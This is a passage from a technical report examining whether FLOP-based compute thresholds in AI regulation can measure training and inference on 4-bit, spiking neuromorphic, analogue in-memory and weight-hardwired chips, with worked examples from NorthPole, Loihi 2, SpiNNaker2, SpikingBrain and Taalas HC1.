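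Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two training runs of a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, one in the 4-bit format NVFP4 and one in 8-bit numbers. The loss was nearly the same in both runs, with a small gap late in training. The finished models scored about the same on most tests, though the 4-bit model was slightly worse at coding. By the 6 × P × D formula, each run used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the EU's lower threshold, so 4-bit training already works at a scale that the rules cover.

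Agrusa and colleagues, several of them at Nvidia, then tested which techniques 4-bit training depends on. They trained two models on up to a trillion tokens each. One has 8 billion weights, and the other has 30 billion but uses about 3 billion for any one token. With the best combination of techniques, the final training loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% higher for the larger one.

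These gaps in loss correspond to larger gaps in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If doubling a run's compute lowered its loss by 3%, a gap of 1.2% would equal losing about a quarter of the compute. The best 4-bit recipes get somewhat less out of each operation than 16-bit training does.

All the recipes that worked kept the last 15% of the network's layers in 16 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-weight model into 4 bits, training failed after about 300 billion tokens, although earlier work had trained small models this way in short runs. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and some that ended up weaker looked better at first. A developer therefore can't rely on a short pilot to learn whether a low-precision method will work in a large run.

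The unconverted layers also limit the speed gain. Suppose a chip's speed doubles whenever the length of the numbers halves, so that 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit. The 85% of the work in 4 bits then takes 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.21 of the time that full 16-bit training would take, and the 15% in 16 bits takes 0.15. The total is 0.36, so the run is about 2.8 times as fast as training entirely in 16 bits, but only about 1.4 times as fast as training entirely in 8 bits. Delays in moving data would reduce both figures.

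Mixing formats also makes it harder to estimate compute from chip-hours. In this example, the chips spend 41% of their time on the 15% of the work done in 16 bits. An outsider who knew only that the developer had used 4-bit training might multiply all the hours by the 4-bit speed, which would overstate the operations by 45%. Using the 16-bit speed would understate them by 64%. Both errors exceed the Commission's 30% margin, so an auditor would need to know how much time the chips spent in each format.

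### How many weights make up for fewer bits?

Researchers have tried to put a price on lost precision by extending the scaling laws. The standard form predicts a model's loss, L, from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), researchers trained models with weights of between 3 and 12 bits and found that a low-precision model behaves like a smaller full-precision one. Its effective size is

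N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per weight and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The table uses γ = 3, an illustrative value, to show the shape of the relationship. The last column is the number of weights a developer would need to match a full-precision model. With the same amount of data, the training operations grow in the same proportion.

| Bits per weight | Effective size | Weights and operations needed |
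|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.5% | 1.0 × |
| 8 | 93% | 1.1 × |
| 4 | 74% | 1.4 × |
| 1 (outside the tested range) | 28% | 3.5 × |

Using eight bits carries almost no penalty, but the penalty rises steeply below four bits. If this curve held for one-bit models, counting them the same as higher-precision models would overstate them by a factor of 3.5.

BitNet did much better than the curve suggests. With γ = 3, a ternary model with 3 billion weights should perform like a full-precision one with 1.2 billion, but in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* the ternary model had a perplexity of 9.91, better than the 11.25 of a full-precision model with 1.3 billion weights. The penalty evidently depends on the rounding method. *QuEST* (2025) allows for this by fitting a separate multiplier for each number of bits under a given method. It tested models with 30 million to 800 million weights, with both inputs and weights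 in short formats. Training was stable even at one bit, but the best trade-off between quality and size came at around four bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also treats lower precision as a reduction in the effective number of weights, with each added bit helping less than the last.

*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, at low precision, a simple statistical model can keep its full effective size but learn as if it had seen fewer examples, with some extra error remaining. This happens when the rounding error is proportional to the size of each number, as it roughly is in floating-point formats. A developer would then need more tokens instead of more weights, which also raises 6 × P × D.

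However, *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that adding tokens to a low-precision run eventually makes the model worse, and that this happens later for larger models, longer formats and smaller blocks. It also found that the earlier precision law predicted results poorly for floating-point formats. The late failure that Agrusa and colleagues saw with an all-4-bit model fits such a limit on data. None of these laws yet gives a regulator a reliable conversion rate between bits and operations, and the rate would probably change with each new rounding method.

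### Training without full-precision weights

A few methods do without latent weights. Bop, an optimiser from 2019, replaces the latent weight with a 32-bit running average of the gradients and flips the binary weight when the average crosses a threshold, so it still needs 33 bits per weight. Bonin's method instead gives each binary weight a buffer of only 2 to 8 bits, which accumulates the part of each update that a one-bit weight cannot represent. When the buffer passes a threshold, the weight flips and the buffer keeps the remainder.

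With a 4-bit buffer, the method stores 5 bits per weight instead of 97. Bonin tested it on small language models with up to 19 million weights in the binary layers, or 70 million including a full-precision vocabulary table. With an 8-bit buffer and a limit on the size of each update, the loss was between 2.3% lower and 2.9% higher than with standard binary training at all six model sizes. The 4-bit buffer fell behind as the models grew, and on one text dataset its loss was 18% higher than the 8-bit buffer's at the largest size.

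Bonin saves memory, which could let a phone or laptop adapt a binary model to its user's data, but still calculates gradients with the straight-through estimator, so the number of operations hardly changes. Other researchers have tried training binary networks without ordinary gradients. This would also remove the multiplication of errors by inputs, and could put most of the operations outside the EU's floating-point definition. Bonin's largest test on Wikipedia text used about 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula, less than a millionth of BitNet's training compute.

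## Can the work of a neuromorphic chip be counted in FLOP?

It depends on the chip. Some chips that their makers describe as brain-inspired run ordinary neural networks, and engineers can count their work as easily as a GPU's. On a chip that computes with spikes, the total depends on the data and on which operations the engineer counts. A fully analogue machine has no separate operations to count.

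### How a spiking chip works

In an ordinary network, every neuron produces a number each time the network runs, but a spiking neuron produces nothing most of the time. It keeps a running total that rises when signals arrive and decays a little at each time step. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a short pulse, or spike, to the neurons it connects to and resets its total to zero.

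Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the neuron keeps 90% of its total from one step to the next. In the first step, a spike arrives through a connection with a weight of 0.4 and raises the total from 0 to 0.4. In the second, the total falls to 0.36, and a spike through a connection with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.86. Nothing arrives in the third step, and the total falls to 0.77. In the fourth, it falls to 0.70, and another spike through the first connection raises it to 1.10, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires.

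Intel's Loihi chips use this design. *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) gives the input to neuron *i* at time *t* as

a_i[t] = Σ_j w_ij × s_j[t − 1]

Here w_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron *j*, and s_j is 1 if that neuron fired in the previous step and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by 1 or 0 needs no arithmetic, so the chip only adds the weights of the connections that carried a spike. Each addition is a synaptic operation.

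Most of the energy saving comes from connections without a spike, which use almost no energy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* (2017). *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports that the first Loihi chip performed 30 billion synaptic operations per second at about 15 picojoules each, which comes to less than half a watt.

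### One layer as multiplication and as spikes

A layer in which 1,000 inputs each connect to 1,000 neurons has a million weights. An ordinary chip needs about two million FLOP to run it. On a spiking chip with 5% activity, 50 inputs fire in a given time step. Each spike reaches 1,000 neurons, so the chip performs 50,000 additions and no multiplications in that step.

That is a fortyfold saving for one time step, but spiking networks usually spread each input over many steps because a single spike carries very little information.

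| Method | Multiplications | Additions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 2.0 million |
| Spikes, 1 time step | 0 | 50,000 | 0.05 million |
| Spikes, 20 time steps | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 million |
| Spikes, 200 time steps | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10 million |

At 40 steps the spiking version no longer saves any operations, and at 200 steps it does five times as many as the ordinary version. Each spiking operation uses less energy, but a plain count does not include that difference.

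The table also leaves out the work inside the neurons. If each neuron needs three operations per step (one to shrink the old total, one to add the new input and one to compare the result with the threshold), the layer needs another 3,000 per step, or 6% on top of the 50,000 additions. If only one input fires, the chip performs 1,000 synaptic operations but still needs the 3,000 inside the neurons, so counting only synaptic operations leaves out three quarters of the work.

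Some synaptic operations require a multiplication as well as an addition. Loihi 2 also supports "graded" spikes, which carry an integer value, as *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) describes. The chip multiplies that value by the weight before adding the result, so one synaptic operation involves two arithmetic operations.

### Three kinds of chip under one name

Writers use "neuromorphic" for chips that have little in common as far as counting goes.

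| Type | Examples | How the chip computes | Can engineers count its operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | Intel Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 | Adds weights when spikes arrive | Yes, but the total depends on the data |
| Digital, with memory beside the computing units | IBM NorthPole | Multiplies matrices of 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers | Yes, as on a GPU |
| Analogue in-memory | IBM's phase-change memory chips, Mythic's flash-memory chip | Lets currents through memory cells do the sums | Only by equivalence with digital arithmetic |

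NorthPole keeps all its weights in memory on the chip, next to the circuits that use them, much as the brain stores what it knows in the connections that do its computing, but it otherwise has little in common with the brain. The Next Platform reported that the chip has a clock, like conventional processors and unlike IBM's earlier spiking chip TrueNorth. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025), a review in Nature, left NorthPole out of its chart of neuromorphic systems because neurons are "not the core compute units". But another review, *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*, includes Mythic's analogue chip while noting that it supports neither spikes nor learning.

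Some spiking chips also do conventional arithmetic. *SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a chip with 152 small ARM processors that sleep until an event wakes them. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes the chip's arrays of ordinary multiply-and-add circuits. A regulator who knew only that a company had used SpiNNaker2 could not tell whether the chip had run spiking networks or matrix multiplication.

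### The case that FLOP thresholds are "inapplicable"

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (February 2026), Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal make the fullest argument that compute thresholds fail on neuromorphic chips. These chips compute only when events arrive, so they perform tasks with very few FLOP. A powerful system could therefore stay far below any threshold, and they conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such chips. They add that export controls based on chip performance may miss the hardware entirely.

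Two further gaps in their account concern learning. Auditors normally inspect a fixed set of weights, but some neuromorphic chips adjust their weights while in use. Data rules assume that training happens before release, on a dataset the developer can document, but a chip that learns from its surroundings has no such dataset.

Few other researchers have addressed the question. Ansari cites their work as a sign that the problem is already urgent, but leaves neuromorphic, quantum and optical hardware out of the survey of governance mechanisms.

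Kashif and colleagues' main evidence is an IBM experiment in which a server with 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights. It produced 28,356 tokens per second while the cards drew 672 watts. That is 42 tokens per joule, about 73 times as many as an Nvidia H100. Kashif and colleagues argue from this result that FLOP-based rules do not capture such gains. They also estimate that NorthPole needs about a hundredth as many operations as an H100 for comparable accuracy.

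### What the NorthPole experiment measured

IBM's own paper, *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole et al., 2024), shows where the factor of 73 comes from. It compares the server with four kinds of GPU, each tested both with one user's request at a time and with a batch of requests. NorthPole handled 28 requests at once throughout.

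| System | Requests at once | Time per token for each user | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 ms | 42.2 | – |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 0.58 | 73 × |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 4.8 | 8.8 × |
| A100 | 64 | 20 ms | 8.0 | 5.3 × |
| L4 | 64 | 46 ms | 19.2 | 2.2 × |

An H100 that serves one request at a time is mostly idle. With 16 requests, it produced eight times as many tokens, and NorthPole's lead in energy efficiency fell below ninefold. The lead over the L4, a low-power Nvidia card, was about twofold, though the L4 took 47 times as long per token. Testing with a single request is fair for IBM's purpose of showing that one machine can be both fast and energy-efficient, but it is a poor basis for a general claim about energy.

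Two other details favour NorthPole. First, Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure how the GPUs' power changed with the number of requests, so they assumed a constant figure (700 watts for the H100), which they acknowledge may understate the GPUs' efficiency. Second, NorthPole used 4-bit numbers for both the weights and the values passing between layers, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit values because no suitable 4-bit software was available. (Kashif and colleagues describe the GPU weights as 16-bit, which misreads IBM's notation.) Appuswamy and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the speed of NorthPole's on-chip memory and only a smaller part to the shorter numbers.

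None of this affects the number of operations, because the model was an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. It has 14 layers, each with about 218 million weights, based on the sizes in IBM's paper and assuming the usual three matrices in each feed-forward block. The output layer adds 201 million, for a total of 3.25 billion. At two operations per weight, a token takes about 6.5 billion operations on either the H100 or NorthPole, plus roughly 5% for comparing it with earlier tokens.

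The experiment therefore does not support the estimate of a hundredfold reduction. Kashif and colleagues derive it from "synaptic events", but NorthPole's cores contain matrix multipliers that perform up to 4,096 4-bit operations per clock cycle. IBM rates them in operations per second, as is usual. *A Scalable NorthPole System* (2025) reports 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for a rack of 288 cards, or about 400 trillion per card.

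Estimating the work from chip-hours would be much less reliable. Each request in IBM's test had a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. Counting both, the 16 cards processed about 57,000 tokens per second, which takes roughly 3.8 × 10^14 operations per second. Their combined peak is about 6.4 × 10^15, so they ran at 3% to 6% of peak, depending on whether IBM counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation or two. An auditor who assumed 50%, as the European Commission did for the H100, would overstate the work by a factor of eight or more. By the same calculation, the H100 with one request ran at about 0.5% of its 16-bit peak.

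The experiment also doesn't test the thresholds that Kashif and colleagues criticise, because those count training compute and IBM built NorthPole for inference. IBM's researchers first trained the model in 16-bit arithmetic on a trillion tokens of computer code, which takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. They then adapted it to numbers with fewer bits using another 8.5 billion tokens, which added less than 1% to the training total. The adapted model solved 29.2% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 30.0% for the original.

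The AI Act's gap for integer arithmetic applies to NorthPole, whose matrix multipliers work on integers, but it would apply equally to a GPU running in integer mode. Loihi 2 also uses fixed-point numbers, a kind of scaled integer. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting a small language model to the chip, which required replacing every floating-point step, including the square roots.

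### How NeuroBench counts spikes

Operations are harder to count in spiking networks, and the field has tried to agree on a method. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark by about a hundred researchers from universities and companies, reports three counts for each network. The dense count includes every connection, whether or not a signal passes through it. The other two leave out connections where the weight or the input is zero. One counts multiply-and-add operations, for inputs that can take many values, and the other counts plain additions, for spikes.

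NeuroBench's documentation, *Synaptic Operations*, gives the example of a layer with three inputs and three neurons, and so nine weights. Three of the weights and one of the inputs are zero. The dense count is nine, but the effective count is four, because only four connections have both a non-zero weight and a non-zero input.

On larger networks the comparison can favour either side. One test measures the share of spoken words that a network recognises. Another measures how much of the variation in a monkey's finger speed the network predicts from recordings of the monkey's brain.

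| Test | Network | Score | Effective operations per pass | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | Ordinary | 97.1% | 7.85 million multiply-adds | 1 | 7.85 million |
| Spoken words | Spiking | 93.5% | 0.365 million additions | 200 | 73 million |
| Finger movement | Ordinary | 0.593 | 3,836 multiply-adds | 1 | 3,836 |
| Finger movement | Spiking | 0.593 | 276 additions | 1 | 276 |

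The spiking network for finger movement matched the ordinary one with a fourteenth of the operations, or a twenty-eighth if a multiply-add counts as two. The spiking network for speech did more than nine times as many operations as the network it was compared with and made more mistakes. Judged only by its count per pass, it would have seemed the more efficient of the two.

Activity levels alone don't give a conversion rate either. In a third test, on video from a car, an ordinary network's effective count was 87% of its dense count, even though 63% of its neurons had an output of zero, which would suggest about a third of the dense work for a chip able to skip zeros. The effective count was higher largely because the network rescaled its signals between layers, which turned many of the zeros into other numbers.

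Yik and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not count the updates inside neurons, because the resources they require depend on the circuit. In the finger-movement network, which has 52 neurons, counting three operations per neuron would add 156 operations to the 276 additions. The method also assumes a digital chip that works in time steps, so it is not yet defined for analogue chips or for chips that run in continuous time.

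For a legal threshold, the choice between the dense and the effective count matters more than these omissions. A developer can calculate the dense count before training starts from the network's design and the number of time steps, but it includes operations the chip skips. For the finger-movement network it is 4,900, or 18 times the effective count. The effective count is closer to the work done, but it depends on how often neurons fire, which nobody knows until the network has run on real data. Neither the AI Act's definition nor California's addresses skipped operations. For a first filter, the dense count is safer because it tends to overcount.

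Manufacturers also have to choose whether to count skipped operations when they rate their machines. In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and rated it at up to 20 quadrillion operations per second on conventional neural networks and at 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. The first figure is 53 times the second. Intel measured the machine's energy efficiency on a network with nine tenths of its connections removed and only a tenth of its neurons active at any time. Such a network needs about 1% of its dense operations, so the larger figure probably counts operations that the machine skipped. Hala Point would take 16 years to perform 10^25 operations at the higher rate and more than 800 years at the lower one.

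### Circuits that do not perform steps

Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. A voltage of 0.2 volts across a cell of 5 microsiemens drives a current of 1 microampere, and 0.1 volts across one of 30 microsiemens drives 3 microamperes. If both cells feed the same wire, it carries 4 microamperes, so the circuit has calculated 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 without a multiplier or adder. *ROMER* (2026), a study of language models on such chips, describes the multiplication of a whole matrix as "a single step".

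Engineers still rate these chips by the number of operations a digital chip would need for the same result. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes an IBM chip whose 64 cores each hold a 256-by-256 matrix of weights. Multiplying one matrix by a set of inputs is equivalent to about 131,000 operations. The chip is rated at 63.1 trillion operations per second, which corresponds to every core completing one such multiplication every 133 nanoseconds.

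This convention works well when the chip is multiplying matrices of known size, and for that work it gives the same total as 6 × P × D. Under a literal reading of the AI Act, the total would be only one or two per cent of that, because the currents are not floating-point numbers. Only the later correction of each core's 256 results uses 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, at a few operations per result. Bit-weighted counting has a separate problem, because a conductance is a noisy physical quantity with no length in bits. Le Gallo and colleagues give a bit length, 8 bits, only for the chip's inputs and outputs.

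General-purpose analogue computers have no agreed FLOP equivalent. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a quantity that decays at a rate proportional to its size. A digital program follows the decay in small steps, each of which takes two multiplications and an addition, ignoring a sign change. Simulating five units of time takes 1,500 FLOP in steps of 0.01 and 15,000 FLOP in steps of 0.001. The analogue version is a loop of two components whose voltage decays in the same way. It takes no steps, so its FLOP equivalent depends on how accurate the digital program is required to be.

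Running time is no better as a measure, because an engineer can make the same circuit run ten times as fast by changing one setting. Ulmann and colleagues suggest using the length of the solution curve, which is the distance the voltages travel on the way to the answer and is the same at any speed. Theorists have proved that this length corresponds to the number of steps on a digital computer, but only loosely, so one could be, for example, the square of the other. This is enough to show that analogue machines have similar limits, but it is far too imprecise to tell whether a training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

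### Chips that learn while they work

A threshold on training compute works only if training ends at some point. The first Loihi chip had programmable on-chip learning rules. A typical rule strengthens a connection when a spike arriving through it comes just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it when the order is reversed. A network using such a rule changes as it runs, and the same spikes serve both inference and training.

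Kashif and colleagues cite IBM's NorthPole paper for the claim that neuromorphic systems rely on continuous learning, but Appuswamy and colleagues describe software that loads the weights onto the cards at the start and leaves them unchanged. The claim fits Loihi and SpiNNaker2 better. Intel presented continuous learning in large language models as something that future systems might achieve.

NeuroBench shows how an operation count can miss what a network learns after its initial training. In its speech test, networks were trained on 100 words and then tested on another 100 from ten new languages, with five recordings of each new word to learn from. A frozen copy of the ordinary network recognised none of the new words. A copy that stored a pattern for each new word, averaged from its five recordings, recognised about 80% of them. Both copies have the same operation count because NeuroBench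 doesn't count the operations used to change a network, only those used to run it.

EU rules would not easily capture learning on a device either. The training total counts only computation done before a model's release, and the one-third rule covers only companies that modify someone else's model. Neither fits a product that keeps learning while its owner uses it. Kashif and colleagues suggest that chips could log how many of their weights change, which would at least show when learning is happening.

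The amounts are small so far. A first-generation Loihi chip running at full speed for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10^17 synaptic operations, so reaching 10^25 in a year would take about ten million chips. Even then, each chip would have learned separately, and no single model would contain the result unless someone combined what the chips had learned. Hala Point, the largest system Intel had built, would perform about 1.2 × 10^22 synaptic operations in a year, an eighth of the EU's lower threshold.

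## How capable are the models that low-power and specialised chips can train and run?

Neuromorphic chips, and chips with a model's weights built in, have run language models of up to about 8 billion weights. Developers trained all of those models on GPUs or similar accelerators. Researchers have also trained networks directly on neuromorphic chips, but these are far smaller and do tasks such as recognising spoken keywords.

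Whether a threshold covers a model can depend on which hardware trained it. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on GPUs and then converts it for a chip that draws a few watts, the training total doesn't change and the EU's presumption still applies. If another developer could train an equally capable model on neuromorphic hardware with 10^23 operations, that model would fall below the threshold.

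### Language models on Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2

Abreu and colleagues moved an existing language model with 370 million ternary weights onto 24 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, one for each block of the network. The model keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them as a transformer does. This suits a chip whose neurons store their own state.

The Loihi chips produced 41.5 tokens per second and used 0.405 joules per token. Two slightly larger transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, produced about 14 tokens per second and used 0.7 to 1.2 joules per token. An H100 running the same model as the Loihi chips used about 10 joules per token, but it was serving a single user and was mostly idle. When it processed a 16,000-token prompt, which keeps a GPU busy, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 millijoules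 for the Loihi chips.

The model is weak. It averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with about 33% for guessing and 51.1% for an ordinary model with 500 million weights. Abreu and colleagues measured the 39.8% on a GPU that imitated Loihi's number formats, then checked that the chip's results closely matched. Their chip count excludes the layers that turn words into numbers and back. Including them would bring the total to 31 chips.

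The researchers had estimated from single-chip tests that the full model would use 59 millijoules per token, a seventh of what the 24-chip system actually used.

SpiNNaker2 has a larger energy advantage on one language model and none on others. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, report that a recurrent language model, which also keeps a running summary, used 0.065 joules per inference on the chip and 1.19 joules on an Nvidia A100, but took eight times as long on the chip. Like a spiking network, the model saves energy because many of its neurons stay inactive.

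When Scholze and colleagues tested conventional layers, SpiNNaker2 used between a twentieth and a third of the A100's energy to multiply a matrix by a single set of inputs, but 1.5 to 4 times as much to multiply two matrices together. The larger of the two matrix-by-matrix tests took 700 times as long as on the A100. SpiNNaker2 spent most of that time fetching numbers from memory outside the chip, because it has only about 20 megabytes on the chip itself. GPUs train large models by multiplying big matrices together, so this weakness is a serious drawback for training a transformer on such a chip.

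### Spiking language models that learned on GPUs

The largest "brain-inspired" language models come from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 7 billion weights and one with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any token. The group started from Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary open model, replaced most of its attention layers with ones that need less computation, and continued training on about 150 billion tokens. They did this on hundreds of GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese chipmaker.

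Pan and colleagues explain that the decay and reset of a normal spiking neuron make large-scale training complicated and unstable, so their neurons don't spike during training. Each neuron produces a whole number, such as 5, which a GPU multiplies by the weights in the usual way. A neuromorphic chip could later send the same 5 as a series of spikes and add the weight each time one arrived. The formula 6 × P × D therefore works for training these models as it does for any other.

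*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, built from Qwen3 4B, that needed fewer than 7,000 A100 GPU-hours, including a version that handles images. The table compares the compute used to train each original model with the compute used to convert it, assuming that the Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion tokens and the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. The conversion figure for the 5B model is an upper limit because it assumes the GPUs ran at full speed throughout.

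| Converted model | Training compute of the original | Compute for the conversion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain 7B | 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.8% |
| SpikingBrain2.0 5B (text only) | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | at most 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.6% or less |

SpikingBrain2.0 got almost all of its ability from Qwen3, the model it was converted from. After only 1.5 billion tokens of further training, it had recovered 94% of Qwen3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Counting only the conversion would therefore wrongly suggest that a capable spiking model needs about a hundredth of the normal compute. The conversion also falls far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models, so the legal duties remain with Qwen's developer.

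The finished SpikingBrain2.0 scored 69.0 on MMLU, compared with 73.1 for Qwen3 4B, and averaged 66.3 over eight tests, compared with 69.6. The gap was much larger on hard reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, SpikingBrain2.0's version for step-by-step reasoning solved 23% of the problems, while Qwen3's equivalent solved 73%. Extra training on answers that the Qwen model had graded raised SpikingBrain2.0's score to 43%.

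These tests did not run SpikingBrain2.0 on a neuromorphic chip. The group designed a small circuit for spiking multiplication, which in simulation drew about half the power of an 8-bit design and took up 29% of its area. Simulating one circuit leaves out communication between chips, which was one of the things that slowed the Loihi 2 system.

Until such chips exist at scale, a spiking model can use more energy than an ordinary one. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compared a spiking model with 194 million weights to a version of GPT-2 of about the same size on the same Nvidia graphics card. The spiking model used roughly 2.8 joules per token and GPT-2 used 0.9, mostly because the spiking model was four times slower. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that, on better hardware, a spiking version of attention would use 85% less energy than the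 normal one in the smallest GPT-2 model but 65% less in the largest, because larger models need more time steps.

### Chips with the weights built in

The most capable model on any of these chips is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It runs on HC1, a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas that is not brain-inspired and whose circuits contain the model's weights. Bajic, who runs Taalas, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 produces 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as its best competitor, and uses a tenth of the power. Bajic also says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months.

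Taalas says the chip measures 815 square millimetres, about as large as a single chip can be, and that its server draws 2.5 kilowatts. The newsletter aicentral reports in *Hardwired* that the server holds ten cards of about 200 watts each. If one card serves one user at full speed, it uses about 12 millijoules per token. The Loihi 2 system used more than 30 times as much energy per token to run a model less than a twentieth of the size.

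HC1's speed came with some loss of quality. It stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that its answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The next generation will use 4-bit floating-point numbers. Users can adjust the model slightly by loading a small set of extra weights, but they can't replace it. *Exstill* (2026) proposes a chip that fixes the model's design but loads its weights from memory, so a new model of the same design wouldn't need a new chip.

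None of this changes the training total. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and did so on GPUs before Taalas received the weights. Bajic plans to put a frontier model on second-generation chips and deploy it in winter. Such a model would very probably have crossed 10^25 FLOP in training, so its developer would already have to notify the Commission. AMD (2026), a large GPU maker, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulators' approval, and it expects to put the technology into its own products.

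The gains claimed for later designs are much larger. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) predicts 1,047 times the energy efficiency of an H100 from a chip that encodes weights in the layout of its metal wires. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains why the savings from fixed weights are limited. The chip no longer has to fetch weights from memory, but a transformer still has to store and reread data for every earlier token (the key-value cache).

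### Results by type of hardware

| Hardware | Model it ran | Where the model learned | Score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | 370 million ternary weights | GPUs | 39.8% on six tests | 405 mJ per token |
| SpiNNaker2, one chip | Recurrent language model | GPUs | – | 65 mJ per inference |
| Simulated spiking circuit | Parts of SpikingBrain2.0 5B | GPUs | 69.0 on MMLU, on GPUs | About half that of an 8-bit circuit |
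| Taalas HC1, one chip | Llama 3.1 8B | GPUs | Somewhat below the GPU version | About 12 mJ per token |

Every language model in the table was moved from other hardware. Where training compute can be estimated, the original models used somewhat less than 10^24 FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold and about a tenth of the higher one. The model that IBM ran on NorthPole fits this pattern. Moving a model to an unusual chip therefore works, at least at this scale, but does not change whether its training compute meets a threshold.

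Training a small model from scratch to imitate a larger one escapes the EU's count, but developers can do this equally well on GPUs, so new hardware doesn't create the gap.

### What neuromorphic machines have trained

SpiNNaker2's small processors run ordinary software, so it can train networks with a wider choice of learning rules than chips with dedicated neuron circuits offer. Scholze and colleagues describe using it to train a spiking network with a method that sends error signals as events. Each training step used 31% of the energy that an Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics card needed. They also describe a recurrent spiking network that learned to pick out spoken keywords on the chip. Training used an eighth of the energy of an older Nvidia GPU, after adjusting for the GPU's low utilisation, but took much longer.

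Both examples save energy, but neither shows a network reaching the same ability with fewer operations, which is what would undermine a compute threshold. Both are also far from language models, and a method that works for keywords may fail at a larger scale, as the 4-bit training runs did when every layer used four bits.

The largest machines could in principle do more. The SpiNNaker2 installation in Dresden has about 35,000 chips. If each chip sustained its best measured speed of 4.56 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the whole machine would perform 1.6 × 10^17 per second, about as many as 80 H100s in the same format. At that speed, 10^23 operations would take a week and 10^25 would take two years. In practice the machine would be far slower, because the chips reach that speed only when all the data fits in their own memory. Scholze and colleagues say the software for using the whole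 machine is still in development.

Intel's Hala Point supports up to a billion neurons and 128 billion connections. It could hold a ternary model of about 14 billion weights if it stored them as densely as Abreu and colleagues did. They expect larger models to scale well because the delay from adding chips levelled off after the fifth chip, but they tested at most 24 chips.

Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University unveiled in August 2025, is larger by neuron count. It has 960 chips, more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion connections, and draws about 2,000 watts. The university compares the machine's scale to a macaque's brain and says it has run a DeepSeek language model for reasoning, writing and mathematics. DeepSeek trains its models on conventional accelerators, so this is another model that was trained on conventional hardware and then moved to specialised chips. The neuron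 count measures the machine's size, like the number of chips in a data centre, and doesn't imply that it can do what a macaque can.

### The argument from the brain

The best reason to think that a capable system could need little compute is that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 GPU can draw 700.

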